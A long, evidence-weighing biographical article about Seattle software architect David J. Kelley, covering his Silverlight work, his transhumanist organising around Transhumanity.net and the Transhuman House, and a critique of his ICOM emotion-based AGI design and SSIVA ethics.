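# David J. Kelley: software engineer, founder of AGI Laboratory and editor of Transhumanity.net

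## Who David J. Kelley is and his paid career in software

David J. Kelley is a software architect from Seattle. Since 2014 he has edited Transhumanity.net, a website about transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He also founded Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a small research company usually called AGI Laboratory. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though definitions vary. Kelley is pursuing it through his own cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind in software that sets out how memory, attention, motivation and action fit together.

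Two better-known men share his name. David M. Kelley founded the design firm IDEO, and the philosopher David Kelley founded the Atlas Society, which promotes Ayn Rand's ideas. David J. Kelley is more easily confused with the IDEO founder because he also spent years designing user interfaces.

Most of the published material about Kelley comes from him, his colleagues and the websites they run. It is good evidence of what he said and when, but weak evidence of how well his systems worked. The evidence for his software career is stronger than for his research, because Microsoft staff, the trade press and other developers wrote about some of the same projects at the time. But they mostly confirm that a project existed, and rarely what Kelley did on it.

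### First jobs and IdentityMine

In a January 2008 post on his blog, Kelley recalled learning to program in C on a Mac in the 1980s and studying photography alongside computer science when he first went to college. The post is among those under Hacking Silverlight's *Anatomy of a Silverlight Animation* (2008). He earned an associate degree in computer programming in 1997 and a bachelor's degree in technology management in 2001, according to *David J. Kelley*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

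The fullest account of Kelley's early work is the author note in SilverlightShow's *Hacking Silverlight*, a listing for a book he was writing. According to the note, he helped design and build large systems for Microsoft, Onyx Software (which sold customer-management software), the web agency Saltmine and the Giordanous Group. The note doesn't date these jobs or describe the systems. Nyne's *David Kelley*, a machine-compiled directory entry, lists him as managing director of the Giordanous Group, so it may have been his own consultancy.

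By 2007 he was at IdentityMine, a firm that built showcase interfaces with new Microsoft technology, where he became a senior software architect. That year Microsoft released Silverlight, a free browser plug-in that let web pages play video, run animations and behave more like desktop programs on both Windows and Macs. It competed with Adobe's Flash. Kelley spent a lot of time on Microsoft's campus, and he built many of the core Silverlight blocks for Popfly, a Microsoft site where people with little programming skill could join ready-made blocks into small web applications.

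### Eight days for the Emmys

Kelley came to specialise in Silverlight through his work on an Emmy Awards site that IdentityMine built for the television programme Entertainment Tonight in 2007. Visitors could mix video clips and play the role of producer. A Linux server running Perl scripts supplied the data that the site used to build parts of its interface. Kelley claimed in January 2008, and for years afterwards, that the team did all this in eight days.

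He told the story at length in Hacking Silverlight's *The Last Silverlight Post* (2012). In his telling, the room goes silent when a project manager announces the deadline. Silverlight is unfinished, only three people on hand know anything about it, and the team has no solid design. But the client is offering a very large sum, and refusing would lose the firm business. Eight days later, a TV crew arrives to film interviews for the launch and finds unwashed developers asleep on the office furniture.

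Kelley drew a lesson about how designers and developers work together. In Silverlight, the look of a screen is stored in a text file written in a markup language called XAML. A designer can open that file in Expression Blend, a visual drawing tool, and move things around while Blend updates the markup. A developer can open the same file in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, and attach the code. Nobody has to recreate the designer's picture in a programming language, a step that often delays such projects by weeks. By Kelley's estimate, the team did in eight days what would previously have taken up to six months.

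IdentityMine certainly built the site. Microsoft's *How the Entertainment Tonight Site was built using Silverlight* (2007), by an employee who had seen the emails during the build, names the partners as Microsoft, Entertainment Tonight, IdentityMine and REZN8. The employee had just watched a Beet.TV interview about the work, which fits Kelley's account of a camera crew. Wildermuth (2007), an outside developer, praised the site in a blog post, *Emmy's using Silverlight is Sweet*, as a great example of what Silverlight 1.0 could do. Andrew Whiddett, commenting on Kelley's 2012 post, recalled leading the project and said he still had nightmares about it.

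Kelley is the only source for the eight days and the six months, and he admitted that the story had "grown some in the telling". He also noted that the team members were very senior and worked more or less around the clock, and either fact would shorten a schedule with any tool. In the same post he wrote that Silverlight was at its best with Model-View-ViewModel (MVVM), a pattern that splits a program so that people can build and test the screen and the logic behind it separately. MVVM depends on data binding, an automatic link between a value in the code and its place on the screen. Silverlight 1.0, which developers scripted in JavaScript, lacked data binding, so MVVM cannot have helped the Emmy team.

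### The Gates keynote, Wirestone and the Microsoft award

In June 2008 Bill Gates gave his last keynote as a full-time Microsoft employee at TechEd, the company's conference for developers, in Orlando. Kelley claimed a part in it in a July 2008 blog post, which survives as a repost on Windows Phone Support (2008) and mentions an interview about "the Silverlight part of the key note that I did". He probably meant that he built the demonstration. Soma, the senior vice president in charge of Microsoft's developer division, presented that segment, according to Microsoft's *Day One at TechEd Developer 2008*. He used the demonstration to show designers and developers exchanging XAML, along with a scrolling list. The webcast also ran on Silverlight, but people outside the hall saw none of this live and got only a loop of spacey music until they gave up, as a columnist reported in Visual Studio Magazine's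 *Tech-Ed* (2008).

Later biographies of Kelley mention more than one Gates keynote, and one adds a keynote by Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive. The TechEd keynote is the only one for which Kelley described a role.

By February 2011 he had moved to Wirestone, an agency, as its principal user-experience architect. There he worked on a wall-sized touch screen for Nike in New York, projects for Microsoft's retail stores, a zoomable mosaic for Nike's Jordan brand, and a free version of the game Simon for Windows Phone 7. Microsoft interviewed him on two of its developer video series that month, as he noted on Hacking Silverlight (2011). According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography from the same period, he had several top-ten Windows Phone apps and about a million downloads.

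Those videos introduced him as a Microsoft Most Valuable Professional (MVP). Microsoft gives this award for a year at a time to people outside the company who share their knowledge of its products, usually by blogging, speaking and answering questions. The award does not come with a job or salary. Kelley says he held it for a total of eight years, but he does not say which ones. He held it in 2011 and still used the title in April 2012, when he was reviewing programming books on Hacking Silverlight (2012).

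### Why Silverlight failed, in his account

In February 2011 Kelley was still defending Silverlight. Under the headline "HTML 5 Is Dead!" he made the milder argument that there was room for everything. He thought HTML5, the new version of the language used to write web pages, was fine for ordinary web content, while Flash and Silverlight suited richer applications that might not run in a browser at all.

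A year later he gave up on Silverlight. *The Last Silverlight Post*, of 21 February 2012, puts most of the blame for its decline on Microsoft. At the company's last Professional Developers Conference, a senior executive said that its future lay in HTML5 and native Windows applications. This alarmed customers, and people who already disliked Silverlight added their criticism. Microsoft tried to calm the reaction with an event for Silverlight 5, but Kelley thought it came too late, and the company undid the effort by splitting up the team and ruling out plug-ins in the Windows 8 "Metro" version of Internet Explorer. New projects dried up and nearly all the user groups closed. Kelley stopped introducing himself as a Silverlight MVP and called himself a "Microsoft MVP" instead.

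Near the end of the post, Kelley briefly mentions a different cause, which is that Apple would not allow plug-ins on the iPhone or iPad. He does not reconcile this with his claim that bad publicity killed a healthy product, which would mean Microsoft could have saved it. Apple's ban seems the stronger explanation, since it also kept out Flash. Silverlight's main selling point was that it was supposed to run everywhere, and it lost that when Apple shut it out of the devices people were moving to. Microsoft's retreat then looks more like a response than a cause. Kelley was right that parts of Silverlight would outlive the plug-in, because Windows Phone 7 ran on Silverlight and Windows 8 kept XAML.

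The post describes Silverlight 5 as released in one passage and as in public beta in another. When a reader pointed this out, Kelley replied that he had written most of the text some time before. He continued to post on the blog, publishing book reviews that spring.

### Whether anyone printed "Hacking Silverlight"

In February 2008, Kelley announced on his blog, Hacking Silverlight (2008), that he was writing "Hacking Silverlight 2.0" for Manning, a publisher of programming books. He was already showing the cover. Manning liked to use old pictures of central European costumes, but Kelley did not want to risk getting a milkmaid, so his cover had a painting of a Polish winged hussar instead. Chapter 1 was to include the eight-day story.

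Several booksellers list *Hacking Silverlight 2*. QBD, an Australian shop, describes it in *Hacking Silverlight 2 by David James Kelley* as a 525-page paperback with a release date of 1 May 2009 and labels it "Out of Print". uRead's *Hacking Silverlight 2* has the same sales description, and Bookswagon's *Buy Hacking Silverlight 2 by David James Kelley* lists the book as out of stock. SilverlightShow gives the release date as 28 December 2009. These listings don't prove that a printed copy exists, because shops create them from data that publishers send out well before publication, and they can stay up after a publisher cancels a book.

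The text itself is better evidence. In November 2010, Kelley's blog offered a free copy of chapter 3, in which guest author Davidson (2010) surveys free Silverlight tools. The chapter mentions the February 2010 Vancouver Winter Olympics and software released that March, so Davidson was still writing after both of the supposed release dates. The chapter also reads like a draft, because the section on a 3D engine says a physics engine will be covered "in the next section", but the section on the physics engine comes earlier.

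So Manning most likely announced the book but never printed it. However, on one of his own later web pages, Kelley lists his past books under the heading "Out of Print", which would normally mean they had once been in print, though he adds that he "wrote all or some" of them.

### Chief technology officer, then Boston Consulting Group

Kelley's career is hardest to follow in the years after Wirestone. On an undated page from about 2020, he lists chief technology officer among the posts he has held, without naming a company. The page is a half-joking character sheet he used to recruit Dungeons & Dragons players, but it includes a rough timeline. He had taken a job in Salt Lake City three years earlier and flown there every week, then found a different job about a year before writing and come home to Seattle. This means he commuted from roughly 2017 to 2019.

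Nyne's directory entry may supply the names, as it lists Kelley as chief technology officer at Hall Labs and at a company named Zensa. Hall Labs is in Provo, Utah, within driving distance of Salt Lake City, so that could well be the job he flew to. Software compiled the entry from unnamed sources, and no statement by Kelley confirms it.

The job that brought him back to Seattle was probably the one at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the management consultancy, whose website he links as his "day job". The title varies with the source:

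- On IAmTranshuman, a site he lists among his own, he is "The Senior Architect (Chief Software Architect)" for BCG's Product Platform Program. The biography has no date, but it also names him as principal scientist of the AGI lab, which suggests 2019 or later.
- In The Org's *David J Kelley*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, he is senior software architect for BCG's "Gamma (Omnia) Group" and a "Security Champion", typically a developer who looks after security within a team. This too is undated.

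Kelley's own site and The Org agree that he was a senior software architect. Only his site adds "Chief", in brackets, and the word may describe his role on one programme more than his rank in the firm. No known BCG page names him, so the company's own wording for his title is missing. The Org's version also looks old because it mentions Gamma, which was BCG's analytics business. In BCG's *Fortune Favors the Bold* (2025), one of the firm's leaders describes Gamma as a step on the way to BCG X, the current technology unit.

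It is unclear whether Kelley still works at BCG. The Org's profile describes him as "currently serving" there, but it is undated and adds that he is not in the company's chart. Nyne's entry suggests that he moved to Mutual of Enumclaw, an insurer in Washington State. The title at the top of the entry, technical lead and architect, matches a job there, and the top title would normally be the current one. But this entry is also undated, and it lists his other jobs out of order.

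On the page of about 2020, Kelley labels BCG his "day job" and AGI Laboratory, where he was founder and principal scientist, his "Night Job". He earned his living at BCG and did the laboratory's research in his spare time, which the page shows he also spent writing three books, editing Transhumanity.net, rebuilding a scientific society's website as a volunteer and sitting on a foundation's board. The labels don show his colleagues' hours or the laboratory's budget. In April 2021, however, Kelley (2021), in *Opportunity to Publish AI Related Papers in Peer-Reviewed Journal*, named the cost of publishing papers and getting them through peer review as one of the bigger problems of working "out of a small lab".

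## Editing Transhumanity.net and organising transhumanists from 2014

Kelley wrote about transhumanism before he edited Transhumanity.net. His Lifeboat Foundation biography, which dates from his time at Wirestone, lists four of his articles. One is about how transhumanist ideas could become popular with the mainstream. Another is titled "Using Religion to Accomplish Long Term Success and Insure Singularity". The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and change becomes impossible to foresee. Both articles deal with how to win over people outside the movement, a problem transhumanists were arguing about publicly by 2015.

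### Three owners in under two years

Hank Pellissier, a transhumanist organiser, set up Transhumanity.net in October 2012. ZeroState, a transhumanist group, took it over in late 2013. A group that calls itself the Foundation took over in June 2014 and relaunched the site that August.

According to *Foundation Projects*, a page on the group's site, members mostly support each other and each other's projects. Four projects belong to the group as a whole: a library, the Transhuman House, Transhumanity.net and a site named The Technocracy. The library matters most to them. They want it to survive for centuries so that today's knowledge could help this civilisation, or the next if this one fails, to start a "post-human" civilisation made up of our descendants or our machines.

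Kelley says on IAmTranshuman that he helped start the Foundation. The members who appear in its posts include several people in Washington State, where he lives, and a doctoral student in botany. The Foundation seems more like a group of friends working on projects than an institution with staff.

Transhumanity.net publishes essays, press releases, sponsored posts and Kelley's own papers. The Foundation says the site also has a daily "AI driven" podcast and supports other people's shows, such as Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.fm. Kelley edits the site, so publication there doesn't show that anyone else checked his papers.

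Transhumanity.net had roughly 81,000 page views in 2015, or about 220 a day. One reader can open several pages, so the number of readers must have been lower. Despite this modest audience, the people running the site decided to pay its authors.

### Dropping Zoltan Istvan

Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, founded the Transhumanist Party and campaigned for two years as its candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. Transhumanity.net endorsed him but later withdrew its endorsement, and many others also turned against him.

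On 2 October 2015 Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, published a petition asking others to disown the campaign, *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy* (Cannon, 2015). It complained that Istvan misrepresented transhumanism, stirred up hostility between cultures and acted without consulting anyone. The first two complaints were mainly about religion. Cannon objected that Istvan presented his own atheism as part of transhumanism, which made Cannon's work among believers harder. He compared Istvan's effect on transhumanism to the effect of the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its publicity stunts, on Christianity.

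Pellissier, the founder of Transhumanity.net, had been secretary of Istvan's party and left it that autumn. In Vice's *The Transhumanist Movement Is Having an Identity Crisis*, he said that the "party" was legally a political action committee, a body that raises and spends money on elections, and that Istvan broke federal rules by advertising it as a party. He also objected to Istvan being both chairman and candidate. The Federal Election Commission declined to comment, leaving the legal accusation unconfirmed, although Pellissier could point to an article in which Istvan admitted to flouting the commission's rules.

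Gennady Stolyarov II, who ran the Transhumanist Party in Nevada, feared that the petition would be more divisive than ignoring Istvan. Amon Twyman, leader of the British party and one of Istvan's advisers, appealed to loyalty and unity. But on 12 October Twyman published his own criticism, objecting that Istvan made statements on behalf of a worldwide party that hadn't agreed to them.

Kelley has a small part in the Vice article. He gave the reporter a wiki explaining how the transhumanist groups related to one another, a subject the reporter found "excessively labyrinthine".

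Istvan answered his critics in that article, though he did not address Transhumanity.net's decision. He called Twyman's statement a power grab and compared the party to a start-up that was still too small for real democracy. He said he would hand it over "when enough people have signed up for it". He doubted Twyman's figure of 500 members in Britain, but insisted that the two were still friends and could easily settle the matter.

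Istvan's better defence was the publicity. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit late in the campaign, he wrote that he had never expected to win and was campaigning to spread transhumanism and policies for longer life. After the election he guessed that perhaps 100 million people had seen the campaign, according to BioEdge's *Transhumanist candidate for president now supports Trump*. Even Cannon agreed that he had promoted some transhumanist ideas very well. But this defence makes the main complaint, that he described the movement badly, more serious. A candidate who might govern could be forgiven for that, but if the whole purpose of the campaign was to show the public what transhumanism is, getting it wrong defeated the purpose. Danaylov (2015), in *Transhumanist Zoltan Istvan on His Presidential Campaign*, noted another problem, that much of the debate had come to be about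 Istvan's personality and leadership style.

### The Transhuman National Committee

In his October 2015 post, Cannon said he hoped that Istvan would reform his party or that somebody would build an alternative, and he offered to support either. One alternative, the Transhuman National Committee (TNC), held an online convention in February 2016 that made Kelley its chair. Mark Waser, later Kelley's research partner, was the committee's technology chair.

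Cannon (2016) kept his word in *Statement to the Transhuman National Committee*, endorsing the TNC's aim of influencing American government on transhumanists' behalf. He praised it for intending to do so democratically, in a way that reflected their diversity, and with "secular neutrality" towards both traditional and emerging cultures. Each of these commitments answers one of the charges against Istvan, but they concern how the TNC would behave and don't specify which laws it wanted.

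Kelley's own appeal for money was no more specific. In *Transhuman Nation Committee Committee Fundraising Event*, a 2016 post on the blogging site Steemit, he argued that Washington needed a lobby for "logical" and "responsible" action. He invited people to become paying members or buy a ticket for a conference, whose entire proceeds would go to what he called the "527 PAC Lobby in DC". Section 527 of the US tax code covers groups that spend money to influence elections and appointments. Kelley's phrase conflates this with lobbying, in the sense of pressing officials over legislation, which has different rules. In either case, the TNC was to seek influence in the capital instead of running a candidate as Istvan's party did.

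The event was the Extreme Futures Technology and Forecasting Conference, also known as the Extreme Futures Technology Fest, in San Francisco on 22 October 2016. Meetup's *Extreme Futures and Technology Forecasting Conference* (2016) gives the programme. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, which encourages thinking on a scale of thousands of years, was to give the keynote. Natasha Vita-More, a well-known transhumanist author, was scheduled for the main slot after lunch. Rounds of short talks and demonstrations of Microsoft's HoloLens headset were planned in between. Kelley was to moderate a forum on technology, society and politics.

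The organisers also asked for white papers and analysis. They apparently meant to combine these into a forecast that would credit each contributor, and they expected the TNC to use it in lobbying and companies to use it in choosing investments. A forecast written to support a lobbyist's case is less useful to investors, who want to know what is likely to happen.

The lunch break included time for two press conferences, one by the TNC and one by Artificial General Intelligence Inc. Kelley reported on Steemit that the company had already committed to paying for a TNC office in Washington. Because he led both organisations, the commitment shows what he intended but not that anyone else was willing to pay. There is no sign that the office ever opened.

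The TNC lost much of its purpose less than four weeks after the conference. Istvan's campaign was over, and Stolyarov became chairman of the United States Transhumanist Party on 17 November 2016. Cannon had praised Stolyarov's work with the Nevada party and wished Istvan had done something similar. Transhumanists who had objected to Istvan more than to the idea of a party could now return to the party.

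The party has outlasted the TNC, which is now inactive. In September 2025, the party was joining a coalition with the Pirate Party (Independent Political Report, 2025). Stolyarov, still chairman, described the coalition as a way to challenge the two main parties while each member kept its own identity.

### The Transhuman House in Provo

The Foundation had wanted a building for years. It first planned a research retreat in a suburb, with a library, workspace and a few bedrooms, open to anyone who shared its goals. It found a four-bedroom house on a quarter of an acre in Seattle, but had only two months to fill it and could not get enough tenants to cover the costs.

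The second attempt, the Transhuman House, began in 2017 in a two-bedroom, 800-square-foot home in Provo, Utah. About six months later it moved to a newer three-bedroom condominium of 1,800 square feet, which the Foundation called version 2.0. Kelley, who had begun his weekly flights to a job in Salt Lake City, about an hour's drive away, at around the time the house opened, ran it himself for the first year. Matthew Lehmitz then looked after it for most of a year and a half, with help from a supporter named Bill.

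Transhuman House, a three-bedroom flat, was meant to be a museum, a research site, an office for transhumanist organisations and a place for visitors to sleep. The books were on display by June 2017, when its *Books Of The Foundation Library* (2017) described a "Transhuman Collection" with authors including Vita-More and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. Later additions included an illuminated copy of Isaac Newton's *Opticks*, a three-volume set of his *Principia*, and an oil relief by Karl Hale, a local member of the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

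The best-documented experiment came from Sage, the botany student, who was designing PlantSat, a small satellite that would grow a plant in low Earth orbit under conditions like those on Mars. The launch was planned for 2019. At the House, Sage tested a sealed container of the kind the satellite would carry. The equipment ran it on a 90-minute cycle, roughly the time a satellite in low orbit takes to circle the Earth, and a camera let people watch remotely. A test in Utah can show whether a plant copes with such short days in a closed system, but it can't reproduce the weak gravity and strong radiation that were also part of the plan. The House's posts describe the design and the ground test but no launch.

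The House relied on rent, and because it was a three-bedroom condominium, one empty room could mean losing a third of its income. During 2019 the resident transhumanists left for jobs and universities elsewhere, and the Foundation could not replace them. It set a deadline for the House to become profitable, missed it, and closed the House on 8 December 2019. Four people spent a couple of days moving the art, books and instruments into storage, but they had to leave behind a touch-screen wall.

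In the spring or early summer of 2020, Kelley and Lehmitz wrote in *The Transhuman House Version 3.0* that the House had been open for "3 years" and had closed "back in November". November is a slip, since the notice of closure gives the date as 8 December 2019. The "3 years" is rounded up, because the House opened in 2017. The Foundation's other figures suggest a little over two and a half years: six months in the first home and more than two years in the second, or a year under Kelley and about eighteen months under Lehmitz.

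The same post announced a replacement for that summer. Version 3.0 would be a model space habitat with an airlock, small enough to tow on a trailer, with exhibits among growing plants. It would have two aquaponic systems, in which fish waste feeds the plants and the plants clean the water for the fish. The systems would share their water but have opposite hours of light. Plants absorb carbon dioxide in the light and release it in the dark, so the swings in the water's chemistry should partly cancel out. Kelley and Lehmitz expected the water to be even more stable than in nature. The House's site has no posts after this announcement, so the habitat was most likely never built.

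### IAmTranshuman and the library

While the House was running out of tenants, Kelley worked on IAmTranshuman, a campaign that asked people why they were transhumanists and published their answers under a shared hashtag. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against ageing, and the sociologist James Hughes both replied. The staff of Transhumanity.net wrote the campaign's blog and kept controversial subjects out of it, perhaps because of their experience in 2015.

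The collection of profiles makes the campaign look bigger than it was. It includes a page for the futurist FM-2030, who died in 2000. The profile of José Cordeiro, another futurist, has a stray footnote number, as though someone had pasted the text from an encyclopedia. The site also planned to rate public figures by how transhumanist their views seemed, but said clearly that a rating didn't mean the person was a transhumanist.

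The campaign also included a library of free stock photographs, a virtual reality museum, and a "world tour" in which supporters photographed themselves with a sign. Kelley was adding a display about the Transhuman House to the museum and wrote that it felt like making a memorial. The campaign had a tentative agreement to put its hashtag on the side of a second PlantSat.

On 18 November 2019, Kelley announced very small grants to be decided by a community vote, according to the list of his posts in Lifeboat Foundation's *About*. The campaign then sought public comment on nominees for an ethics board, mainly to oversee the grants. That was a reasonable precaution for a project asking its own supporters to share out money. The newest item on the site is a call for papers for the June 2021 Collective Superintelligence Summit, which was connected with Kelley's laboratory.

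He also lists the Bias Foundation, or Cognitive Bias Foundation, among his projects. It deals with systematic errors in human judgement, such as noticing only the evidence that supports what one already believes. According to an IAmTranshuman post on the same theme, there are more than 188 such errors.

Kelley joined the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board before most of these activities. The foundation's *Advisory Board* page still lists his old job at Wirestone, so it is poor evidence that he is active in the foundation now. He has written eight posts for the foundation's blog, most recently in April 2021.

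The Foundation Library has lasted longer. After the House closed, several members in Washington State divided the collection among themselves, and Kelley offered to show it by appointment to anyone who came to Seattle once the pandemic allowed. This is awkward for an archive that is supposed to last for centuries, because each part depends on one household. Keeping copies of the same books in several places would protect them. The public books were only part of the library. The Foundation keeps its main preservation site private, so outsiders can't judge how safe it is. Kelley was still cataloguing the library at the end of 2024.

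## Founding Artificial General Intelligence Inc. and designing ICOM with Mark Waser, 2016 to 2019

Kelley was working on a general AI before he had a company to build it. A book chapter he published in 2016 cites web pages about modelling emotions that he had looked up in September 2015 and an email on the same subject from that October. In January 2016 he published a first description of the design, "Self-Motivating Computational System Cognitive Architecture", on Transhumanity.net.

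AGI Laboratory gives 2016 as its founding year on its own page. AI Ecosystem lists the same year in its directory entry, *Artificial General Intelligence Company*, but the entry reads like the company's own publicity and may simply repeat its date. The company was to build Kelley's Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a design in which simulated emotions drive decisions.

No investor or grant is on record, so the money probably came from Kelley, who did the research outside his paid job. He complained about publishing costs, but they were hard to avoid. As he noted on IAmTranshuman's *AGI Laboratory*, a page of posts about the group, specialised scientific conferences often can't afford to subsidise authors. He had commercial hopes for the system, which Artificial General Intelligence Inc.'s *AGI ICOM Research Project*, a page on the Transhuman House's site, marks "Patent Pending 2016".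 Some of the work took place at the House, according to the same page.

The same page introduces the research with a long quotation about a sentient machine overtaking the combined intelligence of everyone ever born. The page doesn't name the speaker, Will Caster, the scientist Johnny Depp plays in the 2014 film *Transcendence*.

### Mark Waser's moral machines

Mark Waser, Kelley's main collaborator in these years, had over 35 years' experience in software and AI. He had built a tool for Citicorp's lease-approval system and a neural network that evaluated heart scans of Air Force pilots. He had also written several papers on how to make an AI moral.

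In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser argued that an AI needs a "self" with its own intentions, because otherwise it has no basis for deciding what matters. A "seed" AI starts small and develops from there. Waser thought that a badly designed self could threaten humanity's existence, and he wanted to give the machine moral emotions that it could not rewrite, just as people cannot rewrite theirs. He drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines morality by its functions, which include limiting selfishness.

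This protects against a machine removing its own conscience, but it also prevents the machine from correcting its designers' mistakes. The method's safety therefore depends on how well they design the conscience the first time.

Another of Waser's papers, *A Myriad of Automation Serving a Unified Reflective Safe/Moral Will*, proposed a pyramid with many narrow models of the world at the bottom and a small set of shared data structures in the middle. A single layer at the top would hold those values, along with the goals and priorities, and control the rest. ICOM similarly has one emotional core that controls many other processes, which may help explain why the two men got on.

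Kelley and Waser wrote at least five papers together between 2016 and 2018. The company's project page names Waser as first author of two early papers and second author of a third, but the later list on Kelley's site credits all three to Kelley alone. The omissions could be carelessness, since the list is informal and does credit Waser on two papers from 2018.

It is unclear whether Waser held a post in the company. His joint papers with Kelley stop in 2018. In 2019, as a member of Richmond AI and Blockchain Consultants in Virginia, Waser alone presented a paper at Stanford on a research platform for raising benevolent seed AIs. Neither man is known to have announced a break, and Kelley included the Stanford paper in his own list.

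### From input to action

In *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence*, Kelley (2016) wrote that he had looked for neglected areas of AGI research and settled on motivation. He wanted a system that would have subjective experiences and act on its own emotions, and he thought that MicroPsi, an earlier architecture driven by simulated needs, came close but fell short.

An ICOM system first turns an input into context. If the input is a sentence, the system works out what the sentence refers to and connects it with existing knowledge. It then attaches a set of numerical emotional values to the result. Kelley and Waser first took the emotions from the Feelings Wheel, a chart by the therapist Gloria Willcox, and then moved to the psychologist Robert Plutchik's simpler scheme of eight basic emotions, including joy, fear and anger.

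The package then reaches the core, the "observer" in the model's name. The core compares the emotional values with the system's current emotional state and needs, and the comparison changes that state. The core does not handle the details of the sentence. If the thought matters enough, the system acts on it, and other components determine how. Kelley compared this to the way people decide to pick up a cup without consciously directing each muscle.

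An example with invented numbers and rules shows why the current state matters, though ICOM's own mathematics is more elaborate. Suppose the system has only two emotions, each running from 0 to 1, and is worried, with fear at 0.6 and joy at 0.2. It receives a message that a backup has finished, connects it with an earlier loss of data, and tags it with 0.5 for joy and 0.1 for fear. If the core averages the tags with its present state, both emotions become 0.35. The system's mood, measured as joy minus fear, improves by 0.4, from −0.4 to 0. If the system acts on any thought that improves its mood by more than 0.3, it will open the backup log.

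Now suppose the same message reaches a system with joy already at 0.5 and fear at 0.1. Averaging changes nothing, so the log stays the same.

Kelley and Mathew Twyman described how they chose an ICOM system's starting point in *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture* (2020). (Twyman is probably the Amon Twyman who led the British Transhumanist Party, since Kelley elsewhere lists him as "M.A. Twyman".) They built in a hierarchy of needs, a set of basic biases and what they called a "forced western emotional model". They also added Kelley's ethical theory at a high level, so that the system would attach emotions to moral questions. Psychologists disagree about how much emotions vary between cultures, and the emotional model builds in one side's position.

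Kelley described general intelligence as an emergent quality of ICOM that would arise from its parts working together, without being programmed into any of them. This is the weakest step in the design. The emotional core explains how a system might choose between thoughts, but not how it would form them, and turning arbitrary input into useful context is most of what makes general intelligence hard. A system with poor understanding would be unable to achieve its goals, even with an excellent motivational system.

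### The isolation studies

Kelley and Waser tested the emotional core separately from the rest of the system. In these "isolation studies", they fed it inputs with emotional values attached and tracked how its state changed. They published on this work in 2016 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. They also covered it in "Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System", a paper for the 2017 conference of the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) Society.

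Kelley and Waser found that the core preferred any input, even pain, to none. They admitted that this looked illogical at first, but thought it made sense for a creature that has to survive in the real world. People also seek out unpleasant stimulation when they are bored enough. Because the behaviour was unexpected and humanlike, the two took it as a very good sign that they had captured the essence of human motivation.

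That is a lot to conclude from one resemblance, because simple arithmetic can produce the same preference. If a programmer makes sadness grow by 0.1 for every step without input, and a painful input adds only 0.05 to fear, then a system built to reduce bad feelings will choose the pain. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, it will choose silence. The result can still surprise the programmer, because the effects of many small settings are hard to foresee, but that surprise isn't evidence of a mind. It would be more impressive if the preference held across a wide range of settings, or if the core predicted a human reaction that psychologists had not yet measured.

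### Announcing subjective experience, then answering the IEEE

On 7 November 2016 the company issued a press release titled "Artificial General Intelligence Inc. creates AI system with Complex Emotional Subjective Experience". It issued a second release two months later, urging calm.

The second was a reply to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft guide to the ethics of AI and autonomous systems from the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers. The IEEE had asked the public for comments by 6 March 2017 and promised to publish them. Artificial General Intelligence Inc. replied on 7 January that the kind of thinking in the draft spread fear and could slow down technology that ought to advance rapidly. It also objected that nobody had shown AGI to be close and that the IEEE had failed to treat pure research separately.

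The second objection is fair, because a laboratory experiment that never leaves the building doesn't need the same rules as a product. But the first doesn't apply to most of the IEEE's guide. The guide's recommendations were for autonomous systems in general, many of which already existed, and didn't depend on when AGI would arrive.

The reply also fits badly with the company's other statements. Waser had warned that a badly designed artificial self could threaten humanity, which is a reason for the caution the company was complaining about. It is also odd for a company that has just announced a machine with feelings to call ethical worries premature. The machine's welfare would be an ethical question, and by the company's account an urgent one, even if Kelley answered that feelings are different from general intelligence and that only general intelligence makes a machine dangerous.

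### Whether a program's consciousness can be measured

Kelley tried to justify the claim about subjective experience in a 2018 conference paper, which presented ICOM as a theory of consciousness and modelled subjective experience mathematically. He defined consciousness as a high-level abstraction that the system's calculations produce. He argued that an experience is subjective only from the core's standpoint, and that anyone outside can open the program, read the emotional values and see exactly what the core is experiencing.

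A second paper, for a March 2019 symposium at Stanford, applied the theory to ways of measuring consciousness. It drew on other theories, including global workspace theory, in which a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, and integrated information theory, in which consciousness is how tightly a system's parts affect one another.

Kelley deserves some credit for defining his terms exactly in a field where people often argue past each other. Many philosophers also agree that the right organisation would be enough for consciousness, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. But reading the emotional values in ICOM's core measures experience only because Kelley defines an experience as a set of those values. By that definition, a spreadsheet with eight columns for Plutchik's emotions and a formula to update them would also have measurable experiences,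 yet few people would worry about deleting it. Kelley needs an independent reason to think that ICOM's numbers come with feelings and the spreadsheet's don't.

Integrated information theory is also awkward support for ICOM, because it contradicts Kelley's description of ICOM as independent of the material it runs on. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised the theory, holds that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the machine and that a conventional computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs.

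### SSIVA and the beings below the line

Kelley developed the Sapient and Sentient Intelligence Value Argument (SSIVA) to answer what people owe machines that might be conscious. Springer published it as a chapter of *The Transhumanism Handbook* in 2019. Sapience here means roughly the capacity to reason and understand, and sentience the capacity to feel.

Kelley starts from the premise that nothing has value unless some intelligence values it, so intelligence comes before every other value. He defines intelligence as the measured ability to understand, use and generate knowledge independently, and holds that it depends on both sapience and sentience. In his view, humans have value for their intelligence and their potential for it, and other systems have value to the degree that they are self-aware or intelligent. He holds that a system that passes a threshold has the same moral standing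 as a person, and suggests extending existing law to machines according to where they fall on this scale.

SSIVA appeals to someone building a machine because any program that passes its threshold gets full standing, whatever the machine is made of and without having to be human. Kelley also wanted a rule clear enough to compute.

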